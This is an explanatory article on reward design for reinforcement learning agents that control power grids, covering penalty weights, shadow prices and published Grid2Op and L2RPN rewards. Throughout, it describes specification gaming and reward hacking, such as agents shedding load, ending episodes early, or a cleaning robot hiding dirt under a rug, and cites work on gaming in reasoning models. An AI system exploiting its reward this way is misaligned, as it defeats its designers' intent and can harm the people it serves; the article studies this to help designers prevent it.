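# Penalty-based rewards and specification gaming in reinforcement learning for power grid control

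## What does a learning agent control in a power grid, and what is specification gaming?

A power grid carries electricity from power plants to consumers over lines that meet at substations. Operators monitor it around the clock and step in when a line carries too much power or a plant goes offline. Reinforcement learning is one way to train software to help them. The software, called an agent, tries actions in a simulated grid, receives a number called the reward after each one, and shifts towards actions that brought higher rewards. Engineers write the formula for the reward, which usually adds points for keeping the grid running and deducts points (penalties) for overloaded lines, unserved customers and voltages outside their limits.

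Specification gaming means earning a high reward under the reward formula without achieving its intended purpose. A grid agent might end its simulated week early to avoid further penalties, or cut off a town to reduce the power flowing through the lines. Whether such behaviour increases the agent's total reward depends largely on the size of each penalty.

### Limits and remedies on a small grid

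Current heats a line, and the heating grows with the square of the current. A hot line sags, and one that sags too far can discharge to the ground, so every line has a thermal limit. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), an operator must also keep voltage between 90 and 110 per cent of its nominal value, or it may collapse and black out the system. Production must also match consumption at every moment.

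The usual measure of stress on a line is its loading, ρ. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) defines ρ as the flow divided by the thermal limit. A line is overloaded when ρ is above 1.

Suppose four substations, A, B, C and D, form a ring, with identical lines between neighbours and a limit of 100 MW on each line. A wind farm at A produces 170 MW and a gas plant at C produces 30 MW. A city at B consumes 150 MW through two feeders, one of 90 MW and one of 60 MW, and a town at D consumes 50 MW. Power divides among the available paths according to their resistance, so nobody can send the wind farm's output down a chosen line. Ignoring losses, 110 MW flows from A to B, 60 MW from A to D, 10 MW from D to C and 40 MW from C to B. Line A–B therefore has a loading of 1.1, meaning it carries 1.1 times its limit.

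If nobody acts, automatic protection disconnects A–B. All 170 MW then flows along the other route, and the loadings on the remaining lines jump to 1.7, 1.2 and 1.5. Those lines then trip too, turning a single overload into a blackout.

An operator could order the wind farm to produce 20 MW less (curtailment) and the gas plant to produce 20 MW more (redispatch). Each megawatt shifted this way reduces the flow on line A–B by only half a megawatt, so the flow falls from 110 MW to 100 MW. Load shedding reduces the flow more per megawatt, but it cuts off customers' power. Disconnecting 14 MW of the city's demand and lowering the wind farm's output to match brings the flow down to 99.5 MW.

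The remaining remedy is a topology action. A substation usually contains two busbars, metal rails to which its lines, plants and feeders connect. At B, the operator can put line A–B and the 90 MW feeder on one rail, and line C–B and the 60 MW feeder on the other. Then 90 MW flows from A to B and 80 MW from A to D, and every line is below its limit without any plant or customer changing anything. *Design and implementation of an environment* (Lerousseau, 2018), which describes an early simulator for this problem, has a very similar example in which splitting a substation brings an overloaded line back to its limit of 100.

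Switching is cheap and redispatch is expensive because the grid company owns the switches but not the power plants. Lerousseau reports that splitting substations makes up most manual interventions at RTE, the company that runs the French transmission grid. But the split creates a risk that the loadings don't show. A–B is now the only line to the 90 MW feeder, so a single fault on it would cut those customers off. Operators usually try to keep the grid secure against the loss of any one element, a standard called "n-1".

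Topology is hard to control because there are so many choices. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) count 55 possible rearrangements for one substation with seven connected elements, and more than 65,000 for some substations in larger grids. Existing optimisation software can't search that many options in time, which is the main reason people think a learning agent might help.

### What the agent sees, does and collects

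At each time step, the agent observes the state of the grid: flows, production, demand, and which lines are in service. It picks an action, such as the split at B. The simulator then computes the next state and returns a reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and one run from start to finish is an episode.

Training aims at the return, the sum of all future rewards, with each multiplied by a discount factor γ once per step of delay:

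G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and even a value close to 1 can sharply reduce the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a reward that arrives a day later, after 288 steps, counts for about 5.5 per cent of its undiscounted value, so a blackout tomorrow weighs very little against a small saving now.

### The simulators

Much of the research on transmission grids uses Grid2Op, an open-source package from RTE that simulates a grid in five-minute steps. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses episodes of 2,016 steps, or one week. The simulator handles voltage and the balance between production and demand, so the agent's main task is to manage the flows on the lines.

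By default, Grid2Op allows a line to exceed its limit for two steps, according to the *Parameters* page of its documentation. On the third step in a row, the simulator disconnects the line, which then stays out for ten steps. A flow beyond some higher multiple of the limit disconnects the line immediately. The agent may rearrange one substation and switch one line per step. In the four-substation grid, it would have two or three moves to prevent line A–B from being disconnected.

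An episode ends early when the grid collapses, which Grid2Op users call a game over. According to Hassouna and colleagues, this happens when a plant or a consumer loses its connection, part of the grid becomes an island, or the software that computes the flows finds no solution. Too much curtailment can also end the episode. If the agent's orders would require the other plants to raise their output by 110 MW in one step, but they can raise it by at most 100 MW, the default rule is game over, although a setting exists that trims the order to what is feasible.

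Under these rules, cutting off the city is not a remedy, because it ends the episode. But that also stops the penalties, so a designer who wants the agent to avoid blackouts has to make sure the reward accounts for them.

RL2Grid, developed by Marchesini and colleagues with grid companies, is a standardized benchmark built on Grid2Op. Before it, competitors each picked their own inputs and reduced list of actions, which made results nearly impossible to compare across papers. The benchmark has 39 tasks on seven base grids of 14 to 118 substations. In 32 of the tasks, the agent changes the topology. In the other seven, it redispatches and curtails generation, and charges and discharges batteries where the grid has them. Each episode lasts a month, and the reward is a weighted sum of terms for survival, line loading and economic cost.

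Another family of environments covers optimal power flow (OPF), the problem of finding the cheapest plant settings that keep the grid within all its limits. Wolgast and Nieße (2024), in *Learning the Optimal Power Flow*, treat OPF as a task an agent can learn by trial and error, without a stock of solved examples. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025) describes the simplest variant, in which the agent sees one state, takes one action and receives one reward before the episode ends. This setup is called a contextual bandit.

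One-step environments have no later steps, so the discount factor has no effect and the agent cannot gain by ending an episode early. The reward depends only on the trade-off between cost and violations, which makes these environments useful for studying the penalty weight, the factor that converts a violation into lost reward. However, results are hard to compare across studies. Wolgast and Nieße found that most publications set up the OPF task in very different ways, and they showed experimentally that these choices change training performance significantly.

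### The L2RPN competitions and their score

Grid2Op became popular through a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), which RTE launched in 2019. The first used a grid of 14 substations and allowed only topology actions. According to Van der Sar and colleagues, later competitions used larger grids, with 36 substations in 2020 and then the full 118, and added redispatch and a simulated opponent that attacks lines. In the 2021 edition, agents had to raise an alarm before they lost control. The 2022 edition, repeated in 2023, used an energy mix imagined for 2050, with less than 3 per cent fossil power.

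For the 2022 edition, Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality*, built the score from costs:

- the energy lost as heat in the lines, at the current price per megawatt-hour;
- the agent's own operations, meaning changes in production at market cost and a fixed charge for battery use;
- a blackout, if one occurs, at the price of all the energy that customers should still have received up to the end of the scenario.

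The organisers then rescale the result to run from −100 to 100, where an agent that never acts scores 0. They call a positive score "already pretty good".

The blackout term is far larger than the others. If the four-substation grid collapses one day into a week, 28,800 MWh go undelivered, whereas curtailing 20 MW of wind for the entire week loses 3,360 MWh. At equal prices per MWh, the collapse costs more than eight times as much. Serré and colleagues say that an agent which finishes a scenario always beats one which doesn't, however little the other agent's actions cost.

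Participants, however, design their own training reward, so an agent doesn't have to train on the L2RPN score that ranks it. Comparing the two helps detect specification gaming. If an agent's training return rises while its L2RPN score falls, it has learned something its designer didn't intend. The score is also only a proxy. It values undelivered energy at the market price, which surely doesn't reflect the harm an outage does to a hospital.

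Most strong L2RPN entries are only partly learned. According to van der Sar and colleagues, every solution after the first competition used an activation threshold, a rule that keeps the agent idle until some line's loading passes a set level. An agent's inaction may therefore come from hand-written code rather than from training. Many entries also simulate candidate actions before choosing one, and the team that placed third in 2022 used no learning at all.

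### What counts as specification gaming

The standard definition of specification gaming, from *Specification gaming* by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In their best-known example, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. They attribute this to a flaw in the task description, not in the learning algorithm. They also count the training environment as part of the task description, so exploiting a simulator bug is specification gaming too.

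Many papers use the term "reward hacking" instead. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some writers reserve that term for what happens during training, while others use it for any exploitation of a scoring rule. The paper's working definition of specification gaming for language models is an action that nobody intended and that scores highly, and both conditions matter for grids too.

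Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined the idea in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the proxy reward, which the agent trains on, from the true reward, which would capture what the designer cares about. The pair is hackable if there are two policies where switching from one to the other raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

Suppose the proxy for the four-substation grid deducts the sum of all line loadings. Splitting the substation fixes the overload without making anyone worse off, but it gives a sum of 2.6. Cutting off the whole city and turning the wind farm down to 20 MW gives a sum of 0.55, so the blackout scores far better. The split even scores worse than doing nothing, which gives a sum of 2.2 and leaves line A–B about to trip.

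Hackability is too easy to meet to be a useful test for real agents. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all policies, including those that choose randomly between actions, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward is constant or both rank every policy identically. No practical grid reward will meet this condition. Calling a grid reward hackable therefore means only that some change in policy would increase the reward while worsening the intended result, not that training would lead to that change.

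Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object to that strictness and add a threshold. They start from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving under which the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does. In L2RPN, the do-nothing agent is a candidate base policy, and a negative score would indicate hacking. It is an imperfect choice because an agent that never acts provides little evidence of how the two rewards compare once an agent does act. A human operator's habits would make a better baseline. The threshold is also lenient. An agent that keeps the grid running but wastes far more wind power than necessary may still do better than the do-nothing agent. Its behaviour would then not count as hacking under this definition, although it could well be gaming under Krakovna's.

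### Gaming, poor learning and caution

A grid agent may behave badly because training failed or because its reward favours the bad behaviour. Running a well-behaved policy and scoring it with the same reward shows which is the cause. If the well-behaved policy earns clearly more than the agent, the problem is in training, but if the agent earns more, the problem is in the reward.

An agent can learn to game its reward even when cheating scores about the same as honest work, if cheating is easier. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) demonstrates this in a toy world where a cleaning robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. The reward comes from a sensor that can't detect dirt under rugs. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written honest policy averaged 23.9 on the sensor's count and a hand-written cheating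 policy averaged 24.0. A trained agent reached 23 and delivered no dirt at all. Hiding dirt takes a single action, while delivering it takes a sequence of them, so an agent learning by trial and error finds hiding first. Osei built the loophole deliberately and trained on one fixed layout, so the experiment shows how gaming can arise but not how common it is.

Sensible caution can look like gaming. Doing nothing is correct whenever every line is comfortably below its limit. In the four-substation grid, curtailing 20 MW would have just cleared the overload. Curtailing 30 MW leaves line A–B at 95 per cent of its limit, and an operator might well want that margin. Curtailing 100 MW is wasteful unless something else on the grid required it. The reward total alone is not enough to tell caution from gaming, so one has to replay the same hours with a milder action and see whether the grid survives.

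Claims that a reward invites gaming also rest on different kinds of evidence. An *observed case* is behaviour seen in a trained agent, like Osei's robot with its rug. A *design warning* is a danger that a designer describes without having shown an agent that exploits it. For example, Grid2Op's documentation advises against a setting that leaves redispatch to the underlying flow solver, because plants might then change output faster than real ones can. An *arithmetic case* follows from a formula alone, as with the sum of loadings above. It proves that the incentive exists, but an agent may never find the behaviour in training. Observed cases are stronger evidence, but researchers still have to rule out poor learning and hand-written rules as the cause.

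## How are overloads, load shedding and voltage violations written into the reward?

Standard reinforcement learning has no separate way to handle constraints, so a designer has to subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation of a thermal limit or voltage band. How strict the penalty should be depends on the application. Wolgast and Nieße note that a slightly high voltage can be fully acceptable in some applications, while in others no violation is.

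### Subtracting violations from the objective

The most common method in optimal power flow is summation, which five of the nine studies in Wolgast and Nieße's overview use:

R = −J − (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …)

Here J is the quantity to minimise, usually cost. Each v is the amount by which the grid exceeds one limit, and each α is the penalty weight for that limit.

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Look-Ahead AC Optimal Power Flow*, give a full example. Their agent sets the output and voltage of 54 generators on a grid with 126 nodes, several time steps ahead. The reward is minus the generation cost, with a separately weighted penalty for each of five violations:

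- real power outside a generator's range, in MW;
- reactive power outside its range, in Mvar (reactive power supports the voltage but delivers no energy);
- output that changes faster than the generator can ramp, in MW;
- line loading above 1, as a ratio;
- voltage outside its band.

A plant or line within its limits contributes nothing, and beyond them the deduction grows in proportion to the excess.

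Summing the terms lets the agent learn about cost and limits at the same time. But the penalty weights have to suit the problem, because an agent may tolerate small violations if the weights are too low and neglect cost if they are too high. Penalties alone may also not be enough to get training started. When Wang and colleagues trained on the agent's raw outputs, the power-flow calculation often failed and the reward settled at a large negative value. They therefore added a routine that adjusts the outputs to meet the ramping limits and match demand before the outputs reach the simulated grid. Some of the final agent's good behaviour comes from that routine.

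### Putting megawatts, volts and euros on one scale

Suppose a generator runs 10 MW above its maximum, a line carries 1.1 times its limit, and a node sits at 115 per cent of nominal voltage when the limit is 110. The three violations are 10, 0.1 and 0.05. If the penalty is their sum, the generator's violation counts 200 times as much as the node's, although nothing about the grid makes it 200 times as serious. If the designer measures voltage in volts instead, the 0.05 becomes 20,000 on a 400 kV network, far more than the other two violations combined.

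A penalty weight is a price, in euros per megawatt or euros per volt. Markets set a price for a megawatt-hour but not for a volt above the limit, so the designer has to choose the voltage weight.

Some designers rescale each term to a standard range first. Marchesini and colleagues do so in RL2Grid, where the reward is:

R = αR_survive + βR_overload + ηR_cost

R_survive is a positive constant for each step survived, normalised by the episode's length, and lies between 0 and 1. R_overload adds up the spare capacity on all lines, counting an overload as negative, and lies between −1 and 1. A disconnected line contributes a fixed penalty. R_cost covers redispatch and energy losses, and lies between −1 and 0.

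Rescaling makes the weights easier to read, but the designer still has to choose how much each term counts. Dividing a cost by its largest expected value already sets how much a euro counts, and α, β and η then change it again. The resulting weights can look arbitrary. D3QN-2020, an agent in the survey by van der Sar and colleagues, combines four terms with weights of 30 for operating costs, 200 for lines close to overflow, 20 for distance from the original topology and 3 for spare line capacity. Readers can infer little about the designer's priorities from these weights without knowing the range of each term.

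### Linear, squared and fixed penalties

The shape of a penalty matters as well as its weight. A linear penalty deducts the same amount for every extra megawatt of violation, while a squared penalty deducts more for each megawatt than for the one before. A linear penalty of 10 per MW and a squared penalty of 1 per MW² both deduct 100 for a 10 MW violation. For a 1 MW violation, the linear penalty deducts 10 and the squared penalty deducts 1. For 30 MW, they deduct 300 and 900 respectively.

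Suppose that exceeding a limit saves 5 euros per MW. Under the linear penalty, each megawatt over the limit saves 5 euros but adds a penalty of 10, so the best policy stays at the limit. Under the squared penalty, the net gain from a violation of v megawatts is 5v − v², which is largest at 2.5 MW. A larger weight shrinks this violation but never removes it, because the slope of a squared penalty is zero at the limit. However, the squared penalty discourages large violations more strongly, and it penalises two overloads of 5 MW less than one of 10 MW, while a linear penalty treats them as equal.

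A fixed penalty does not depend on the size of the violation. RL2Grid has a set of constrained tasks that record violations as a cost separate from the reward. The overload cost is 1 for each line above its limit plus 1 for each line that the simulator has disconnected to prevent damage. A line at 1.01 times its limit adds as much as a line at 1.8 times its limit. An agent that brings a line down from 1.4 to 1.1 gets no credit, which makes the limit harder to find by trial and error. But the smallest violation receives the full penalty, so the agent has less incentive to run lines slightly over the limit.

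### Paying for cost savings only when every limit holds

Replacement avoids the trade-off between cost and violations by never counting both at once. In the notation above, with P for the total weighted penalty:

- R = −J + k, if every limit holds;
- R = −P, otherwise.

The offset k is needed because costs make −J negative. Without it, a valid state that costs 5,000 euros would score −5,000, far below an invalid state with a small penalty.

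Wolgast and Nieße test two ways to set k. They draw 1,000 random states with random actions, compute the objective for each, and set k to either the worst value in the sample or the mean. Suppose the costs run from 2,000 to 10,000 euros with a mean of 5,000. With k = 10,000, valid states score between 0 and 8,000 and every invalid state scores below 0. But the reward can drop by 8,000 when a line goes a fraction of a megawatt over its limit, and neural networks have trouble learning such a sudden drop. With k = 5,000, the drop is smaller, but a valid state that costs 9,000 euros scores −4,000, which may be worse than a mild violation.

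They expected replacement to stop the agent from accepting violations in exchange for savings. They also expected it to slow learning about cost, because the agent gets feedback on cost only when it satisfies every limit. They based both predictions on the formula, not on their training results.

A staged reward extends the idea by giving each kind of failure its own band. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-Converging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Dispatch of Large-Scale Power Systems*, use one for transient security, the ability of a grid to ride through a sudden fault such as a short circuit. The rotors of all generators have to keep turning in step, and after a fault they can drift apart. The simulation runs for ten seconds after each fault in a preset list, and the grid counts as unstable once two rotors are more than 180 degrees apart. The reward has four stages:

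- −1000, if the power-flow calculation finds no solution;
- from −500 down to −999, if the grid loses stability, with a larger deduction the earlier this happens;
- from 0 down to −499, if the grid stays stable but breaks a voltage, generation or line limit, in proportion to the weighted violations;
- 2000 × (1 − C/C_max), if every limit holds, where C is the generation cost and C_max its maximum.

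The reward for the last stage can't fall below zero, so it needs no offset. Xiao and colleagues chose the factor 2,000 so that a good solution usually scores around 1,000. They measure instability by how long it lasts in the simulation, because the duration changes more smoothly than the final angle between the rotors and gives the agent a signal of whether it is getting closer to a stable grid.

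With these bands, any stable state also scores higher than any unstable one, even if the stable state has a severe overload. Once the weighted violations reach 499, further violations don't reduce the reward.

On 10,000 new scenarios, the trained agent satisfied all limits in 99.80 per cent, against 97.91 per cent for a comparison agent. Failures on ordinary limits fell from 2.03 to 0.01 per cent of scenarios, but losses of stability rose from 0.04 to 0.19 per cent, or from 4 scenarios to 19. The reward alone can't explain either change, because the comparison agent also had a staged reward, though with a different measure of instability. It also received more inputs and trained without the preparatory stage and parallel exploration that Xiao and colleagues added.

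### Unserved demand

Grid2Op ends the episode ("game over") when a customer goes unserved, so load shedding has no per-megawatt penalty. Instead, the agent receives the terminal penalty, if there is one, and loses all the rewards it would have collected afterwards. RL2Grid's constrained tasks also record a separate cost of 1 when generation falls short of demand and another 1 when part of the grid becomes an island, with an allowed total of zero.

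An agent that restores power after an outage needs something finer, because customers are already without power when it starts. Dolatyabi, Farajzadeh Bavil and Khodayar (2025), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration*, train several agents that open and close switches on a local network. They share the reward:

r = α·ΔP − β·(losses / 2400 kW) − λ·ξ

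ΔP is the increase in restored power since the last step, with each customer's power multiplied by a priority from 1 to 10. Restoring 100 kW at priority 10 therefore counts for more than restoring 900 kW at priority 1. The 2,400 kW is the total generation available, and ξ represents all violations of voltage, line and generation limits.

Since ΔP measures only changes in restored power, its values over an episode add up to the final restored power minus the initial amount. Restoring a hospital in the first step therefore gives the same undiscounted total as restoring it in the fiftieth, and only the discount factor gives the agent a reason to restore power sooner. The formula also has one weight λ for all violations, so the units inside ξ determine how much a volt counts against a kilowatt.

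The simulator applies these penalties instead of ending the episode or blocking infeasible actions, so the agents can learn to repair a violation they have caused. On a test network with 123 nodes, the agents restored an average of 2,294 kW, or 95.6 per cent of the available generation, over five training runs. The evaluation measures restored power, consistency between runs, speed and training time, but not the violations that remain, so the 95.6 per cent figure is weak evidence that the agents respected the limits.

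### A survival reward that taught almost nothing

The simplest reward for topology control depends only on whether the grid collapses. *Curriculum Based Reinforcement Learning of Grid Topology Controllers to Prevent Thermal Cascading* (Ramapuram Matavalam, Guddanti and colleagues, 2021) started with such a reward on a grid of 14 substations, simulated in PyPowNet, the predecessor of Grid2Op. The agent received +1 after each step, or −1 if its last action led to a collapse. It learned with A3C, which trains many copies of an agent in parallel and pools what they learn.

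After 5,000 episodes, the agent could not keep the grid running for more than 50 steps, about four hours of a simulated week. The total reward is correctly highest for the agent that survives longest. But each step earns +1 whether the lines are half empty or about to trip, so the agent gets no signal that high loading is dangerous until the grid collapses.

The replacement adds up a score R(ρ) for every line and gives −100 if the episode ends in a collapse:

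- R(ρ) = 0.95 − ρ, if ρ is at most 0.95;
- R(ρ) = α(0.95 − ρ), if ρ is above 0.95, with α at least 1.

The new agent kept the grid running for more than 200 steps in a few scenarios, although most still failed after about 100. The improvement can't be attributed to the reward alone, because Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues had also halved the list of actions from 312 to 156 by removing duplicates, and cut the agent's inputs from 438 numbers to 164. A later agent, D3QN-2022, trained on survival alone with a reduced set of actions and inputs, so a survival reward may still be workable.

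The larger improvement came from a curriculum that starts with line protection switched off and enforces it in stages, while α rises from 1 to 5 to 10. The agent trained with this curriculum completed 120 of 150 test weeks, whereas an agent with the same reward format but no curriculum failed within 500 steps in most of them.

The reward favors fixing an overload only if the slope α is steep enough. In the four-substation grid from earlier, splitting substation B changes the loadings from 1.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6. The reward after the split is 1.20. Before the split it is 1.75 − 0.15α, which is 1.60 for α = 1 and 0.25 for α = 10, so fixing the overload scores higher only when α is above about 3.7. In the first stage of the curriculum, where α is 1 and overloaded lines never trip, an agent on this grid would score best by leaving the overload alone.

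Ramapuram Matavalam and colleagues argue that the best policy under the new reward is also the best under the old one. This claim seems too strong. With their discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of −100 incurred 100 steps later is discounted to about −0.6, so the reward for slightly wider margins now can outweigh the penalty for a later collapse.

### Rewards built from line loadings

Later agents use several other formulas, which van der Sar and colleagues collect in their survey. The most common is the margin reward, one of Grid2Op's defaults. A line's margin is M = max(0, 1 − ρ), and the reward is the sum of 1 − (1 − M)² over all lines. For a line within its limit, this term equals 1 − ρ², so an extra megawatt reduces the reward more on a full line than on an empty one. For an overloaded line, the term is 0, however large the overload. One agent, A3C-2020, penalizes larger overloads more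 by also deducting 50 × (ρ − 1) for each overloaded line.

The maximum-loading reward considers only the most heavily loaded line:

- 2 − ρ_max, if ρ_max is below 0.95;
- 2 − 2ρ_max, otherwise.

The reward combines a fixed penalty with a linear one. When the loading crosses 0.95, the reward drops from 1.05 to 0.10, then falls twice as fast as before as the loading rises. A second overload does not lower the reward further if it is smaller than the first.

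AlphaZero-2022 uses a reward of the form e^(−u − 0.5n), where n is the number of lines out of service. If any line is overloaded, u is the sum of the loadings of the overloaded lines. Otherwise, u is the amount by which the highest loading exceeds 0.5, or zero if it does not exceed 0.5.

The energy-loss reward is total consumption divided by total generation, minus 0.9. If the lines lose 2 per cent of the power generated, the reward is 0.08. It contains no thermal limit, so it penalises overloads only indirectly, because heavily loaded lines tend to lose more energy.

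The four-substation grid shows how differently these formulas rate the same remedy:

| Reward for one step | Line A–B overloaded | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 1 | 1 |
| RL2Grid overload term, before normalising | 1.80 | 1.40 |
| Margin | 2.47 | 2.10 |
| Margin with A3C-2020's overload penalty | −2.53 | 2.10 |
| Maximum loading | −0.20 | 1.10 |
| AlphaZero-2022, before scaling | 0.33 | 0.67 |

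As before, the plain sums over all lines give the overloaded grid a better score, because the split sends more power along the longer route. The energy-loss reward has the same problem here, since losses rise by about 9 per cent after the split if all lines have equal resistance.

This example works through the arithmetic of a single step on a very small grid. If the agent does nothing, A–B soon trips and the episode ends, so an agent that looks a few steps ahead should still choose the split, but one that looks only one step ahead may not. According to the survey, DDQN-2019 trains on a scaled margin reward and, while exploring, simulates its most promising actions and takes the one with the highest immediate reward. Van der Sar and colleagues warn that this method can miss actions whose benefits come later.

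None of these formulas contains a voltage term. Voltage affects the reward only if it causes the power-flow calculation to fail, which ends the episode.

### Published combinations

Most topology agents combine one of these formulas with separate rewards for special events. The table shows a selection from the survey and uses the survey's labels for the agents. An action is illegal if it is unavailable at that moment, for example because a line is under maintenance.

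| Agent | Reward per step | Game over | Illegal action | Episode completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN-2019 | Margin, divided by n | −1 | – | – |
| A3C-2020 | Margin with overload penalty | −200 | – | – |
| Binbinchen-2020 | Maximum loading | −300 | −10 | +500 |
| SMAAC-2021 | Energy loss | −1 | −0.5 | – |
| D3QN-2022 | 1 for survival | 0 | – | – |
| PowRL-2022 | Maximum loading | −300 | – | +500 |
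| Curriculum-2023 | Maximum loading | −10 | −10 | – |
| HRL-2023 | Margin, divided by n | −0.5 | – | – |
| LJNAgent-2024 | Maximum loading, plus 4 for doing nothing | −10 | −10 | – |
| BDQN-2024 | 0.7 × unused generating capacity, weighted by cost, plus 0.3 × average spare line capacity | −20 | – | – |

Some of these entries are less certain because van der Sar and colleagues took the reward from the published code when a paper didn't document it. In one case, the code differs from the designers' slides.

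The penalties for a game over run from 0 to −300, but they can be compared only between agents with the same reward per step. Binbinchen-2020 and Curriculum-2023 both use the maximum-loading reward, which is 1.1 per step when the most heavily loaded line is at 90 per cent. At that rate, a penalty of −300 cancels the reward from about 23 hours of normal operation, and a penalty of −10 cancels about 45 minutes' worth. Curriculum-2023 subtracts the same 10 points for an illegal action as for a blackout, though after a blackout the agent also loses all later rewards.

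## How large must a penalty be before breaking a limit stops paying?

Suppose a remote plant produces power at €20 per megawatt-hour and sends it to a city over a line with a limit of 100 MW. The city consumes 150 MW and has its own plant, which produces power at €50 per megawatt-hour. The cheapest dispatch within the limit takes 100 MW from the remote plant and 50 MW from the local one, for €4,500 an hour. Taking all 150 MW from the remote plant costs €3,000 an hour but overloads the line by 50 MW.

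Each megawatt above the limit replaces a megawatt of local generation and saves €30 an hour. This saving is the limit's shadow price, the gain from relaxing the limit by one unit.

Now let the reward be the negative of the total cost, including a linear penalty of w euros an hour for each megawatt of overload. An overload of x megawatts gives a total cost of 4,500 − 30x + wx euros an hour. With w = 20, overloading by 50 MW costs €4,000 an hour, compared with €4,500 for the secure dispatch, so an agent that maximises the reward will overload the line. With w = 40, the same overload costs €5,000 an hour and the secure dispatch is cheaper. Overloading lowers the total cost only when w is below 30, the shadow price.

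Mathematicians call a penalty exact if the best solution under the penalty is also the best solution with the limit enforced. *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) states that, for problems with many limits, a single linear weight applied to all of them must exceed the largest Lagrange multiplier, the mathematical term for a shadow price. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) calls the smallest sufficient weight the "least exact penalty parameter".

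The best policy overloads the line by the full 50 MW at any weight below 30 and not at all at any weight above 30. At exactly 30, every overload from 0 to 50 MW costs the same €4,500. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which applies the rule to learning agents, also allows a weight equal to the largest multiplier and concludes that the penalised and original problems then have the same solutions. The tie at 30 is a counterexample, so the weight should be strictly larger than the largest multiplier.

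Since weights of 40 and 4,000 lead to the same best dispatch, a designer needs only an upper estimate of the shadow price. One source is the day-ahead electricity market, where plants sell power for the following day. *Structural Misalignment in Financial Transmission Rights* (2026) describes how this market produces a shadow price for every line limit. The price of power at each location is an energy component plus an adjustment for congestion. In the example, power is worth €20 at the remote plant and €50 in the city, so the line's shadow price is €30. Markets don't produce shadow prices for voltage limits, but a conventional OPF solver can produce a multiplier for them too, in euros per volt.

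### Squared penalties, fixed penalties and charges on the flow itself

A squared penalty with weight w changes the total to 4,500 − 30x + wx², which is lowest at an overload of 15/w megawatts. That is 15 MW for w = 1, 1.5 MW for w = 10 and 0.15 MW for w = 100. The overload never reaches zero at any finite weight because a squared penalty is smooth at the limit, without the kink that a linear penalty has there. *A unifying theory of exactness of linear penalty functions II* (2018) explains that an exact penalty must, in general, have a kink at the solution. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, smooth penalties typically match the constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity.

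A designer who knows that w = 10 leaves an overload of 1.5 MW can start the penalty at 98.5 MW so that the flow settles at 100 MW. The overload may therefore not matter much in practice, although the correction is only right for one shadow price.

A fixed penalty that is too small has the opposite effect, making only the largest violations profitable. If the agent loses €1,000 for each hour the line is overloaded, a 10 MW overload that saves €300 an hour loses money, but a 50 MW overload that saves €1,500 an hour is profitable. A fixed penalty therefore has to exceed the largest total saving the agent could make by breaking the limit.

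Some rewards penalize the flow on a line even when it is below the limit. Suppose the agent pays c euros for every megawatt on the line, and nothing extra for an overload. If c is below 30, it sends 150 MW over the line. If c is above 30, it shuts down the remote plant and the city pays €7,500 an hour for local power. No value of c makes 100 MW the single best flow.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticise formulas that add the constrained quantity itself to the objective with a fixed weight. They give a curved one-dimensional problem where every weight leads to an extreme solution that either breaks the limit or stays much further below it than necessary. They explicitly exclude classical penalties, which apply only to violations, so their criticism doesn't cover the linear penalty above. It does cover rewards for spare line capacity, which several topology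 agents use, because these rewards discourage loading without indicating where the limit is.

### The threshold changes from hour to hour

The shadow price depends on the agent's alternatives, which change constantly. If the local plant's fuel gets more expensive and its power costs €80, the shadow price rises from €30 to €60. The secure dispatch now costs €6,000 an hour, while the dispatch with the 50 MW overload still costs €5,000 at a weight of 40, so a penalty that previously deterred the overload no longer does.

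The shadow price also depends on the layout of the grid. In the four-substation ring from earlier, moving one megawatt of production from the wind farm to the gas plant reduces the flow on the overloaded line by only half a megawatt. If the two plants differed in price by €30, each megawatt of relief would cost €60. In a large grid, even the best available plant may have a much weaker effect on the line, which raises the shadow price.

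When an agent can make on/off decisions, a penalty that deters small violations may not deter large ones. Suppose the local plant also costs €1,000 an hour just to keep running, so the secure dispatch costs €5,500. With a weight of 40, a 10 MW overload raises the total, including the penalty, to €5,600. But switching off the local plant and overloading the line by 50 MW brings the total down to €5,000. The saving per megawatt is €30 for the small overload and €50 for the full one, and the weight must exceed the larger figure. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness* develops part of its theory for local solutions, where the penalty only has to make nearby alternatives worse, but a grid agent that can switch plants and lines isn't restricted to those alternatives.

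The threshold also depends on the units and the time step. Many rewards measure an overload by the line's loading ρ rather than in megawatts. A shadow price of €30 per megawatt is €3,000 per unit of ρ on a 100 MW line and €30,000 on a 1,000 MW line. Using the same weight of 10,000 per unit of ρ on both lines would deter overloads on the small line but leave them profitable on the large one. If the agent pays for energy in five-minute steps, €30 per megawatt for an hour becomes €2.50 per megawatt for each step, and a per-step penalty has to be compared with that smaller figure.

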